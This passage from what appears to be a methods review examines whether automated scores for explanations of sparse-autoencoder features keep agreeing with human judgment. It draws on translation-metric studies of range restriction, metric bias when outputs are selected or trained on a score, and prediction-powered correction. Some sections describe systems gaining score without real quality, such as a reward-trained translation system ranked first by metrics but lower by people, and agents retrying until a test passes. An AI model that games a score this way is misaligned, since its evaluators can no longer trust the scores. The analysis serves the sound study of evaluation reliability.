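Deutsch and colleagues selected pairs that were close in score, while Ma and colleagues selected the systems that people rated highest. Someone who sees a new explainer gain 0.01 in average fuzzing score needs to know how often a gain of that size is real, so the pairs should be close in score. Pairs that are close in human rating show whether a score exaggerates trivial differences.

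### Range restriction

Much of this decline would happen even if the metric worked equally well at every level of quality. Suppose a score follows human ratings along a straight line, with some random scatter around it. If the ratings are less spread out, the line accounts for less of the variation in scores, but the scatter stays the same size. A correlation of $r$ then becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

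where $u$ is the standard deviation of the ratings in the narrow group divided by that in the full group. In the full group, the line accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance in scores and the scatter for $1-r^2$. Shrinking the spread by a factor of $u$ multiplies the first part by $u^2$ and leaves the second alone, and $r'$ is the square root of the line's new share. If $r$ is 0.8 and $u$ is 0.25, then $r'$ is $0.2/\sqrt{0.36+0.04}$, or about 0.32.

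The formula assumes a linear relation, equal scatter everywhere, and selection directly on one of the two variables. If researchers select by score instead, $u$ has to be the ratio for the scores. The formula is for Pearson's correlation, so it doesn't apply directly to the Kendall correlations of Peyrard, Bhandari and Deutsch. It can't turn a positive correlation negative, so the negative values among the top translation systems must come from chance or from a real failure of the metric.

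The English–Kazakh data allow a rough test. Every metric scored the same systems, so a single value of $u$ should explain all the changes when the two outliers go. A value of 0.4, chosen here to fit, gives these predictions:

| Metric | All 11 systems | Without the outliers | Predicted by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| ESIM | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| chrF | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
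| TER | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The formula predicts well for four of the six. Range restriction alone can therefore explain BLEU's fall from 0.85 to 0.58, without assuming that BLEU is worse at judging the better systems. TER, which counts the edits needed to reach the reference, fell further than predicted, but with only nine systems this could be chance. YiSi-2 doesn't fit the assumption of a straight line, because its correlation doubled without the outliers.

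The correlation alone can't separate range restriction from real decay, but the slope and the scatter can. Here are three invented pools of explainers:

| Pool | Spread of human ratings | Rise in score per rating point | Scatter of scores | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all explainers | 20 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| strong explainers, score works as before | 5 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
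| strong explainers, score has decayed | 5 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

In the second pool, the score still rises as much as before when an explanation improves, and averaging over more features could reveal the difference. In the third, the score hardly rises when an explanation improves. Using more features would make the averages more precise, but small biases in the score could easily outweigh the weak signal that remains.

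Human ratings also become less reliable when the explanations are close in quality. If ratings have a reliability of 0.8 in a varied pool, real differences account for 0.80 of the variance and the raters' noise for 0.20. When the real differences shrink to a quarter of their size, their variance falls to 0.05 but the noise stays the same, so the reliability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 0.2. Even an automated score that measured quality perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the ratings.

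### When the systems change in kind

Real decay in a metric's agreement with people can happen when new systems make different kinds of mistakes. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002. Yet according to a 2018 review by Reiter, which Mathur and colleagues summarize, its correlation with human ratings for English–German and German–English varied from year to year between 2006 and 2016. The correlation was low for most of the period up to 2012, possibly because strong systems built on hand-written rules, which later mostly disappeared from the competition, tended to get low BLEU scores. Most metrics had high correlations again when neural systems took over, so a change of systems can also make a metric look better.

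Dai and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which GPT-3's summaries got much lower automatic scores than those of specially trained models, but people preferred GPT-3's. The metrics ranked the systems in the wrong order, which is more serious than losing precision among similar systems. In translation, however, Freitag et al. (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, found that metrics trained on human ratings still performed well on translations by language models in the three language pairs they tested.

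The best metric can also differ between sets of summaries. Bhandari and colleagues found that MoverScore and JS-2 agreed best with people on the summaries from 2008 and 2009. For newer systems that copy sentences, both were among the worst metrics, with correlations of only about 0.1 with human ratings. ROUGE-2 did best over all the newer systems.

Something similar could happen with feature explanations, since weak and strong explainers probably fail differently. Suppose a weak explainer gets the topic wrong for 20 percent of features and is slightly too broad for another 20 percent. A better one gets the topic wrong for only 2 percent but is still too broad for 20 percent. The best one also gets the topic wrong for 2 percent but is too broad for only 5 percent. Detection with random inactive texts catches wrong topics but seldom catches explanations that are slightly too broad. If explanations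 with the wrong topic score 0.50 and all others 0.95, the three explainers average 0.86, 0.94 and 0.94. Someone who compared the first two would conclude that the score works, but someone who then used it to compare the last two would see no progress.

Scores can also cluster near the maximum. In Jin and colleagues' study, a typical feature already had only about one mistake. If explainers improve further, many features will have perfect scores, and the remaining differences will depend on one or two texts. This violates the range restriction formula's assumption of a linear relationship, so the correlation can fall further than the formula predicts.

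### When the scorer changes

The scorer is also a language model, and scores can change a lot when researchers replace it with a better or cheaper one. BLEU is a fixed formula, so this problem is new with model-based scores. In Chen's experiment, Jev's average simulation score was about 1.7 times that of Llama 3.1 8B for the same explanations and texts.

When Paulo and colleagues compared two scorers, the choice of scorer mattered more for simulation than for detection and fuzzing, probably because simulation requires a number for every token, which leaves more room for differences in skill. The similar score distributions they found for detection and fuzzing are only partly reassuring, because two scorers can produce the same distribution and still rank the features differently. Jin and colleagues did compare rankings and found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 agreed closely, but scorers from different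 companies or several generations apart may not agree as well.

Suppose a paper reports 0.70 for an old explainer with an old scorer, and a later paper reports 0.78 for a new explainer with a new scorer. Scoring both sets of explanations with both scorers shows where the increase comes from. These numbers are invented:

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old explanations | 0.70 | 0.77 |
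| New explanations | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The new explainer accounts for 0.01 of the increase, and the new scorer for 0.07.

The two scorers in the table could also disagree. If the new explanations scored 0.68 with the old scorer and 0.80 with the new one, the old scorer might be failing to follow longer or more technical explanations. Or the new scorer might be rewarding something other than accuracy, such as a style it shares with the new explainer. The scores alone don't show which is happening, so people would have to apply some of the explanations to the test texts by hand. A new scorer also needs its own control with shuffled explanations, because a more capable model may be better at guessing the answers from how the test was built.

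### Rechecking a score on current explainers

The safest response is to repeat the comparison with human judgments whenever explainers improve substantially, using explanations from the models people currently use. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for several sizes of score difference as well as over all pairs. A report on feature explanations could give the pairwise accuracy for differences of up to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, with the number of pairs for each.

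Telling strong explainers apart takes many human judgments. If people prefer explainer A's explanations to explainer B's 55 percent of the time, it takes about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the preference is real. Deutsch and colleagues suggest using human judgments to compare similar systems directly instead of rating every system separately.

It should be easier to measure how well a score works on close pairs of single feature explanations than on close pairs of summarization systems. A summarization study with 16 systems has only 120 pairs of systems, and few of them are close. But if two explainers describe the same 10,000 features, they produce 10,000 pairs of explanations, many of them close in score. The recorded activations also provide part of the reference without extra work. Ranking whole explainers still requires a varied set of them.

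To track progress, researchers can keep one scorer frozen, with the same model version, prompt and settings, and run it on a fixed set of features and test texts alongside any newer scorer. An open model is better for this because companies retire closed ones. The fixed texts should include hard counterexamples from the start, because a set that only catches wrong topics can't distinguish between explainers that rarely get the topic wrong. Researchers also need to replace the set from time to time, particularly if anyone has used its scores to train or select explanations.

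## What happens when explanations are selected to score well

Researchers can have an explainer write ten explanations of a feature, score them all, and keep the one that scores highest. They can also train an explainer on the scores, or have an agent revise an explanation until it passes a test. If the scores have any validity, these methods should produce better explanations, but the scores will usually rise by more than the explanations improve. One reason is that scores are noisy, so the highest-scoring explanation was probably luckier than the others. The other is that if the scorer makes the same mistakes every time, selection also favors explanations that those mistakes overrate.

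### Luck

Suppose the scores of ten explanations of one feature vary normally around 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest of ten values is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 0.877. If real quality accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance in scores and chance for the rest, then

$$\text{expected real gain} = \rho \times \text{gain in score}$$

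With $\rho = 0.4$, 0.031 of the winner's 0.077 lead is real improvement. The other 0.046 is luck, and it disappears when researchers score the winner again on new texts. Choosing the top scorer was still worthwhile, since choosing the truly best of the ten explanations would have gained only 0.049.

Choosing from more candidates raises the winning score without changing the proportion due to luck. The best of 100 is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. The relevant $\rho$ is the reliability across explanations of the *same* feature. These often differ less than explanations of different features, so $\rho$ may be lower than a reliability measured across features.

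### Errors that repeat

Now suppose that real quality accounts for 40 percent of the variance, errors that the scorer repeats on any set of texts for 30 percent, and chance for 30 percent. A very long test would remove the chance part. These are the winner's average leads over the ten candidates' mean:

| Test used for selection | Lead when selected | Lead on new texts, same scorer | Real improvement |
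| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| very long | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.037 |

Scoring the winning explanation again on new texts removes the effect of luck, but the scorer still overrates it. The long test finds better explanations but slightly increases this overestimate, because without the noise, selection is also better at picking explanations that benefit from the scorer's repeated errors.

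Translation researchers call this second problem metric bias. They have studied it closely because many translation systems now use quality metrics to choose their output.

### Choosing translations with a metric

A translation program traditionally outputs a sentence to which its model gives a high probability. Beam search, for example, builds a translation word by word and keeps only the few most probable versions at each step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric instead:

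1. Draw many candidate translations at random from the model.
2. Treat each candidate in turn as if it were a correct human translation, and use the metric to score the others against it.
3. Output the candidate with the highest average score.

If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidates and $u(h,y)$ is the metric's score for $h$ when $y$ is the reference, the choice is

$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{H}} u(h,y)$$

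Suppose the candidates are "The train leaves at noon", "The train departs at noon" and "The coach leaves at noon". The metric scores the similarity of the first and second at 0.9, the first and third at 0.5, and the second and third at 0.4. The candidates' average scores against the other two are therefore 0.70, 0.65 and 0.45, so the method picks the first. It favors a translation that resembles many others because it assumes the model is right more often than it makes any one particular mistake.

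Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 candidate translations per sentence and compared them with one another, which takes a million comparisons. Professional translators marked errors in the English–German output using the MQM system of error points. Translations from beam search averaged 2.03 error points. Choosing candidates with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, lowered the average to 1.57 or 1.66, depending on the version of BLEURT. Choosing them with YiSi raised it to 2.45, although the YiSi score improved.

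BLEURT selection therefore produced better translations, but BLEURT also overrated them. The newer version scored its own selections at 79.0 and a human translation at 75.6, but the professional translators gave the selections 1.66 error points and the human translation only 0.39.

The same team tried a cheaper method that scores each candidate once, using a metric that compares it with the source text and needs no reference. This is called quality estimation (QE). Three professional translators rated the results from 0 to 6:

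| How the system chose its output | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | BLEURT | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 43.4 | 10.8 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| highest COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 39.8 | 4.05 |
| highest COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 63.1 | 3.44 |

Each of the two COMET-QE metrics scored the other's selections above beam search output, while people rated both sets of selections below it. Checking one of these metrics against the other would have missed the problem, but BLEURT revealed it. Freitag and colleagues found that some of the selected sentences had nothing to do with the source. In MBR decoding, such a sentence would score badly because it differs from the other candidates. QE selection doesn't compare candidates with each other, so it picks a bad one whenever the metric mistakenly scores it highest.

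The candidates also have to be good. With a smaller translation model, BLEURT selection raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55.

### When a different metric doesn't help

Many researchers assumed they could avoid metric bias by selecting translations with one metric and evaluating them with another. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this on translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 128 candidates per text. The baseline was greedy decoding, which outputs the most probable token at every step.

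Selecting translations with MetricX, a neural metric, raised the average score on another neural metric, XCOMET-XXL, from 82.3 to 85.5 over 14 language pairs. The score on chrF, which only counts character sequences shared with a reference translation, fell from 57.2 to 50.3. The disagreement alone doesn't show which metric is right, because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

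Human annotators therefore rated translations of 400 source texts in each of six language pairs, with the same annotator rating every translation of a given text. Translations selected with a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. In four cases they were significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese–English and MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam, even though these translations had scored significantly better than the greedy ones on other neural metrics.

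The best method overall was an ensemble. It ranked the 128 candidates on each of several metrics, including neural ones and ones that match words or characters, and chose the candidate with the best average rank. People rated its output significantly better than greedy decoding (p < 0.001). These are the average error points by type of text for two of the language pairs, where lower is better:

| Texts | Greedy | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | Ensemble |
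| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.52 | 3.74 | 2.16 |
| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.11 | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.87 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 5.43 | 3.83 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 4.16 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.62 | 2.06 |
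| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.28 | 2.21 | 1.58 |

The ensemble did better than greedy decoding on five of the seven types of text, while CometKiwi23-XXL did worse than greedy decoding on all seven. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, and each translation had only one rater.

One Chinese text said that a seller had not shipped an item yet but could do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller "don't have it in stock yet", which lost ten points for accuracy. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 gave it lower scores than the greedy version, and the ensembles did not select it. Kovacs and colleagues think ensembles help because each metric overrates some bad translations, but not always the same ones as the other metrics.

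It is less clear why BLEURT selection helped in 2021 while selection with a single metric mostly didn't in 2024. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection once helped mainly by improving fluency, and that language models now write fluently without it. The loss of accuracy would then outweigh any remaining benefit. If that is right, selecting explanations by score could also help a weak explainer and harm a strong one.

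Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found the same problem when language models act as judges. When the judge Prometheus 2 selected Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. This comparison included no human ratings, so it shows only that the other metrics didn't improve along with the judge's score.

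They also used metrics to select 80,000 examples from 10 million to train a small model. This was less harmful. For English–Chinese, the model trained on data selected with CometKiwi scored better on all nine metrics than the one trained on random data. But three metrics each gave the highest score to the model trained on data selected with that same metric, so the scores couldn't show which selection was best.

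### The WMT25 rankings

The organizers of the 2025 WMT translation task published an automatic ranking before the human one. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that it might favor systems that use quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose their output. For most language pairs, the ranking, called AutoRank, averaged five metrics after putting them on a common scale. Two were language-model judges and three were neural metrics trained on human ratings. The organizers hoped that a mixture would reduce the bias, but noted that trained metrics often agree with one another and that some teams had used the judges in training too.

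A system by Tencent, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that later had human evaluation. In the human ratings, reported by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, it had the highest score of any machine system in only one of those 15, English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Here are both systems on five language pairs. AutoRank is best at 1, and human scores run from 0 to 100:

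| Language pair | Shy: AutoRank | Shy: human | Gemini: AutoRank | Gemini: human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| English–Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

Tencent had trained Shy-hunyuan-MT by reinforcement learning, with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge. AutoRank used a smaller version of the same metric and the same kind of judge, running on different models. Kocmi and colleagues say this overlap may explain the discrepancy, but they can't be sure because the systems differ in many other ways. The training probably also helped, since Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the small, open systems on ten language pairs.

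Another likely cause of the Arabic result is that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and most trained metrics aren't given the target language or dialect. In the preliminary figures, both language-model judges scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, at 84.5 to 75.0 and 79.5 to 76.3. The three trained metrics all scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher and outweighed the judges in the average, which doesn't help much when most of the metrics in it share the same weakness.

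For 2026, WMT decided not to release preliminary automatic results. It also planned to have people evaluate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones people would evaluate.

### Selecting explanations of features

The evidence on metric bias so far comes from translation. The closest comparison for features is the crowd-worker study of image models, where Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its concepts. It had a large lead when explanations were scored with SigLIP, but the lead almost disappeared when they were scored with human labels that didn't start from SigLIP's estimates. Metric bias would produce this pattern, but so could errors by the workers.

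In 2024, Choi and colleagues trained explainers for text features on feedback from a simulator. This training rewards an explainer for whatever raises the simulator's score, so a high score from the same simulator can't show how much of the gain is real. The translation results can't show how large the bias is for these explainers either. Measuring it requires comparing trained and untrained explainers on the same features, using human labels or at least a scorer that wasn't used in the training.

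Some of what selection exploits may be in the test and not in the scorer. Suppose an explainer proposes three explanations of the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". These are invented balanced accuracies on two tests, one with random inactive texts and one in which every inactive text contains "stop" in some other context:

| Explanation | Random inactive texts | Inactive texts with "stop" |
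| --- | --- | --- |
| "the word 'stop'" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The correct explanation scores lower on the first test because its condition is harder to apply, and the scorer misses it in a few active texts. The broad explanation is easy to apply, so the scorer makes no such errors. If researchers selected the highest-scoring explanation for each of thousands of features, or trained an explainer on the selected explanations, they would get simpler and broader explanations with higher scores.

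Agents that revise explanations add another form of selection. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention agents that test explanations (Han et al., 2026) and a method that revises them in response to counterexamples (Ma et al., 2025). Hard counterexamples help, but an agent that keeps trying until it passes can pass by luck. Suppose an explanation lets the scorer answer 75 percent of questions correctly, and passing requires 18 right answers out of 20. The explanation has a 9 percent chance of passing a single test. If the agent makes ten revisions that change nothing important and tests each on new texts, the chance that at least one passes is 62 percent. If passing required 180 right answers out of 200, passing by luck would be practically impossible.

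Using the same texts for every revision causes a different problem, because the agent can add exceptions that fit only those texts. The agent may need to see its mistakes to improve, so the final score should come from texts that neither it nor the explainer has used.

### Which defenses work

Scoring the selected explanation on held-out texts corrects for luck and for explanations that fit the test items too closely. Researchers need one set of texts for writing explanations, another for selecting them, and a third that they use only once, after the selection. In the example with ten candidates, scoring the winner on the third set would lower its apparent lead from 0.077 to 0.054. The remaining overestimate comes from the scorer, so held-out texts would not remove it.

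A scorer from another model family can avoid part of the first scorer's repeated error. Language models tend to rate output from their own family higher, so using the same model to write, select and evaluate explanations is the worst arrangement. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. They are trained on much of the same text with similar methods, and the training that makes them helpful may give them similar standards for a good description. Two models might both score "the concept of a buffer" higher than a clumsy but more accurate explanation about words that start with "buff". If half of the first scorer's repeated error also occurs in the second, the second would measure a lead of 0.042 in the example, when the real improvement is 0.031.

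A similar effect occurred with two translation metrics, COMET and BLEURT, whose scores had a correlation of 0.75 on single translations. Pombal and colleagues found that selecting translations with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET did. They attribute this to the close relationship between the two metrics.

An ensemble of scoring methods works better when the methods err for different reasons. For features, researchers could combine detection on hard counterexamples with simulation and a test on generated texts, instead of asking three language models the same questions. Ranking the candidates on each score and averaging the ranks, as Kovacs and colleagues did, avoids the need to put the scores on one scale. Once researchers have used an ensemble to select explanations, however, none of its methods can independently evaluate them.

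Another approach compares candidates directly. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a round-robin vote between candidate translations and reports that it correlates much better with human judgments than standard selection by quality score. A vote between explanations would still depend on the voters' shared preferences.

Pombal and colleagues designed a method called MintAdjust to correct the inflated score. It uses a set of other metrics to predict the score from the metric used for selection, and it is trained only on translations that were not selected with that metric. It then replaces the selected translations' scores with its predictions. On WMT24 data, this ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The same approach could be applied to scores for feature explanations, for example by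 training on unselected explanations to predict fuzzing scores from detection and simulation scores. The correction would still miss any error that all the scores share.

A human audit is the only one of these checks that doesn't rely on another automated score. It has to test the winning explanations, because automated scores can agree with people on ordinary explanations but not on those selected for high scores. For a random sample of features, people could apply the winning explanation and a randomly chosen losing one to the same new texts, including hard counterexamples, without knowing which is which. Comparing their labels with the recorded activations shows how much better the winning explanation really is. The bias is the difference between this improvement and the improvement in the automated score.

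It also helps to look separately at cases where the scorers disagree, because they can show what the scorer gets wrong. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with COMET, about a third of the texts accounted for its disagreement with chrF, while on most of the others the two metrics still changed in the same direction. Cases chosen for disagreement aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't be included in the estimate of average bias. If the audit results are used for further training or selection, the next round will need a new audit.

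## Combining a few human judgments with many automated scores

Most studies that collect human judgments of explanations use them to decide whether an automated score could replace people. Researchers can also use these judgments to correct the automated average, by scoring every explanation automatically, having people judge a random sample, and estimating the average's error from that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small set of human labels alone gives a noisy estimate, while a large set of language-model judgments alone gives a biased one.

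### Correcting the automated estimate

The statistical method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt it to comparing two translation systems:

1. Score both systems' translations of every text with an automatic metric.
2. Choose $L$ texts at random and have people rate both translations of each, leaving $U$ texts unjudged.
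3. On the judged texts, measure how much the metric's differences between the systems deviate from the human ones.
4. Take the metric's average difference on the unjudged texts and correct it by that deviation.

If $d_j$ is the human difference on text $j$ and $f_j$ the metric's difference, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unjudged}} f_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{judged}}\left(d_j - \lambda f_j\right)$$

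The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the metric counts. At 0, only the human ratings matter.

Suppose people judge 200 of 1,000 texts and system B leads by 3 points on average. The metric has B ahead by 6 points on those 200 texts and by 5 on the other 800. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 5 + (3 − 6), or 2 points. It may seem odd that this is below the human figure, but the formula can be rearranged:

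$$\hat\delta = \bar d + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unjudged}} - \bar f_{\text{judged}}\right)$$

According to the metric, the 200 judged texts happened to suit B slightly better than the rest did, so the estimate falls below 3.

The rearranged formula also shows why the estimate is unbiased. The judged texts are a random sample, so the metric's average is the same on both parts apart from chance, and the bracket is zero on average. This holds for any fixed $\lambda$ and however biased the metric is. A bad metric can only add noise, and a well-chosen weight prevents even that:

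$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(d,f)}{(1+L/U)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

In practice, researchers have to estimate this weight, usually from the same human ratings. Doing so introduces a small bias that shrinks quickly as the sample grows, and can make the confidence intervals slightly too narrow.

### How much human work it saves

With the best weight, the share of human ratings saved at equal precision is

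$$\text{saving} = \frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the human and metric *differences*. When unjudged texts are plentiful, this is about $r^2$, which *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also gives as a rule of thumb for estimating an average.

| Correlation of differences | Saving | Judged texts that do the work of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4% | 192 |
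| 0.4 | 16% | 168 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 128 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 72 |

If there are only 1,000 texts altogether, the 128 judged texts in the third row do the work of about 187, not 200.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. People had rated every system's translations of 1,098 to 1,955 texts, so the researchers could treat the full human average as the truth, hide most of the ratings, and measure how well each method recovered that average. They drew 20 to 200 texts with human ratings and 800 without, repeating the draw 1,000 times for each sample size. With GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from scores alone contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

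Averaged over pairs of systems, though, the best metric in each dataset reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 9 to 19 percent, or from 200 to 163 at best. These metrics' correlations were well below the 0.6 in the example.

The idea also has a history of small savings. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used the same kind of correction for summaries and answers to questions, and cut costs by 7 to 13 percent. They proved that no other unbiased estimator using the same metric can guarantee a lower variance, so a cleverer formula won't help much. Better metrics will, and so will less noisy human ratings. If the raters' noise has $\gamma$ times the variance of the real differences between items, and $\rho$ is the metric's correlation with noise-free ratings, their result gives

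$$\text{saving} = \frac{\rho^2}{1+\gamma}$$

For overall ratings of summaries, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could reduce the number of ratings needed by only half. When people edited the summaries instead and the researchers counted the edits, $\gamma$ was 0.36 and the maximum reduction rose to 74 percent.

In simulations with only 20 judged items, Gao and colleagues' standard significance test falsely detected a difference up to 12.3 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the human and metric differences together, kept this rate at about 5 percent.

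### Ranking metrics by what they save

Averaging $r^2$ over all pairs of systems gives what Gao and colleagues call the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. It can rank metrics, and the ranking differs from the one given by soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which measures how well a metric's own averages compare systems. These are some of the 31 metrics on the English–German data from 2022, with ranks in parentheses:

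| Metric | Saving ratio | SPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX XL (MQM 2020) | 0.155 (1) | 0.819 (6) |
| COMET-22 | 0.140 (3) | 0.810 (7) |
| COMET-20 | 0.091 (10) | 0.848 (1) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.038 (18) | 0.800 (9) |
| BLEU | 0.013 (30) | 0.708 (27) |

COMET-20 is the best choice for someone with no human ratings who has to rank systems by their scores. MetricX is a better choice for someone who can collect a few hundred ratings, because its errors on single texts are smaller relative to the differences it detects, and the correction removes its average bias.

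To check whether the ratio predicts real savings, the researchers counted how many human ratings each test needed to detect a difference 80 percent of the time. Across metrics, the ratio's correlation with the number of ratings saved was between 0.86 and 0.99. However, the ratio doesn't measure agreement, because squaring removes the sign. A metric that reliably preferred the worse translation would still get a high saving ratio.

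### Two explainers, or two SAEs

Gao and colleagues tested the method only on translation, so how much it would reduce human labeling for feature explanations is unknown. The procedure would be simplest for two explainers that describe the same SAE. Researchers would automatically score both explanations of every feature, draw a random sample of features, and have people apply both explanations to the same test texts. Comparing people's labels with the recorded activations would give a human-derived score for each explanation. Then $d_j$ is the difference between the two human-derived scores of feature $j$, $f_j$ is the difference between its automated scores, and the formula applies unchanged.

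The correction would also remove the average effect of metric bias. If one explainer had been trained to get high automated scores, its lead on the features that people judged would be smaller under human labels than under automated scores.

Two SAEs have no features in common, so each needs its own random sample and its own correction:

$$\hat\delta = \left[\bar y_1 + \lambda_1(\bar f_{1,\text{unjudged}} - \bar f_{1,\text{judged}})\right] - \left[\bar y_2 + \lambda_2(\bar f_{2,\text{unjudged}} - \bar f_{2,\text{judged}})\right]$$

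Here $\bar y$ is the average human-derived score on an SAE's judged features, and $\bar f$ is now an average automated score instead of an average difference.

The unpaired form usually gives a less precise estimate. In the translation data, it raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11 to 167 percent on average, depending on the dataset. The metrics correlated better with human scores in this form, averaging 0.27 to 0.43 for single systems, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between systems. A likely reason is that human and metric scores both depend on how hard a text is to translate, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes this shared effect.

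Explanations could easily show the same pattern, because some features are much easier to explain than others. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1 for each explainer and correlate at 0.7 between explainers. The variance of the difference between two explainers' scores is then 0.6 if both explain the same features, and 2 if they explain unrelated sets of features. Suppose also that automated scores correlate at 0.69 with human scores of single explanations (roughly the rank correlation Paulo and colleagues found for fuzzing), but that differences in automated scores correlate at only 0.3 with differences in human scores. The correction then reduces the variances to about 0.55 and 1.05. It saves a much larger share of the human labels in the unpaired comparison, but that comparison still needs nearly twice as many labels as the paired one.

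### What the correction can't repair

The estimate converges on the score people would give if they judged everything, and that score may be wrong. If raters overrate long explanations, the corrected scores for those explanations will also be too high. If the test texts contain no hard counterexamples, raters will overrate a broad explanation just as an automated scorer does, so the correction will not remove the error.

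The judged sample also has to be random. Suppose a scorer overrates 900 ordinary features by 0.02 and 100 contested ones by 0.20, an average of 0.038. Researchers who sent only contested features to people would subtract 0.20 from the average for the whole dictionary. They can still favor contested features if they record each feature's chance of being selected and weight the judgments to match. If people judged half of the contested features and a tenth of the ordinary ones, each contested judgment would count twice and each ordinary one 10 times, and the expected correction would again be 0.038. Choosing new items in response to earlier labels is harder to handle. Most of this work assumes that items aren't chosen that way, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent extensions that allow it and develops one for ranking language models.

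Current studies of features sometimes collect human ratings that could correct the average automated score, but don't use them for that. In *From Input to Output* (2026), which presents an agent that explains SAE features, two researchers independently rated 40 features without seeing the automated scores. The features came from different layers and from groups with low, middle and high scores. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the automated ones on 38 features and the other's matched on 37, which the paper reports as evidence of agreement. If the features in each group were chosen at random, the same ratings could correct the average score by weighting each group by its real size, although 40 features would leave a wide margin of error.

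The correction applies only to averages. Knowing that scores are 0.04 too high overall doesn't show which explanations are wrong, so individual features still need checking.

### Sending people to selected features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a system that helps experts decide which features to inspect and sorts failures by their cause. They used it on 16,384 SAE features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained every feature, and each explanation received fuzzing, detection and embedding scores, giving nine scores per feature.

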